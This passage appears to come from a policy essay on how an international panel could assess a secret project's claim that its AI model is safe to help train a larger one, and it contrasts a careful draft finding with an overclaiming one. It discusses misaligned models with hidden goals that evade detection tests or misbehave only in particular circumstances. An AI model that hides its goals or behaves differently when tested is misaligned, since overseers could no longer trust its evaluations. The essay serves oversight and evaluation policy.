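The project might ignore the panel, and a military one probably would, but the finding would have other readers. Allies deciding whether to join would want to know how far to trust the announcement, and so would legislators who had to fund the next stage. Employees with doubts could cite a public finding in an internal dissent without revealing anything secret. The panel could help all of them by publishing its conditions before any project made a claim, so that nobody could accuse it of inventing them to embarrass a particular government. The non-military limit might keep the UN panel from commenting at all, in which case the job could fall to the International AI Safety Report.

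The risk of lending the project legitimacy is harder to avoid. If the panel responds at all, the project could truthfully say that an international panel of scientists had considered its safety claim, and it could quote the conclusion ("the claim holds") without the condition. The panel can reduce this risk by stating at the start of the finding that it has not seen the evidence, and by putting each condition in the same sentence as the conclusion that depends on it. It should also refuse private briefings that it isn't allowed to describe. If the panel stayed silent, though, the project's announcement would be the only statement available.

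Readers might also take "the panel found no evidence of danger" to mean that there is no danger, a misreading that WHO's advisory group avoided by its choice of words. Numbers can help, because a reader who learns that a clean result from a 70% test leaves about a one-in-eight chance of misalignment is unlikely to feel reassured. The panel would have to explain that the one in eight depends on an assumed starting point, and critics would attack that assumption. That seems acceptable, because the critics would have to say what starting point they preferred.

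### Two draft findings

A panel could soundly write the following about the announcement:

> The project states that its model is aligned well enough to help train a larger one. The panel has not seen the evidence and cannot say whether this is true. Published methods of detecting hidden goals have missed many deliberately misaligned models, and the panel knows of no published method that could establish the claim (high confidence). The project may have better methods. Its tests would be strong evidence only if they detect nearly all misaligned models, including those that misbehave only in particular circumstances, and the project has reported every test it ran on the version that will do the training.

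Every sentence in this draft would stay true whatever the project's files contained. The panel's high confidence applies only to the literature, which reviewers can check. The panel weakens its finding by admitting that the project may have better methods, but without that admission it would be claiming to know the state of secret research.

A panel that wanted to sound more helpful might write this instead:

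> The panel reviewed the project's safety claim and found no evidence that the model is misaligned. Extensive testing found no hidden goals, and the model has run for a year without incident. The panel therefore has medium confidence that the project can safely train a larger model.

"Reviewed" suggests that the members read the tests, but they had read only the announcement. The second sentence repeats the project's statements as if the panel had established them. The members had examined no evidence to support medium confidence. The last sentence also moves from the present model to the larger one, which nobody has tested because it does not exist yet.

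The opposite mistake would be to write that the project's claim is false, or that the project is hiding a dangerous model, perhaps because the project refused to answer the panel's questions. A refusal from a project that keeps everything secret is no evidence either way.
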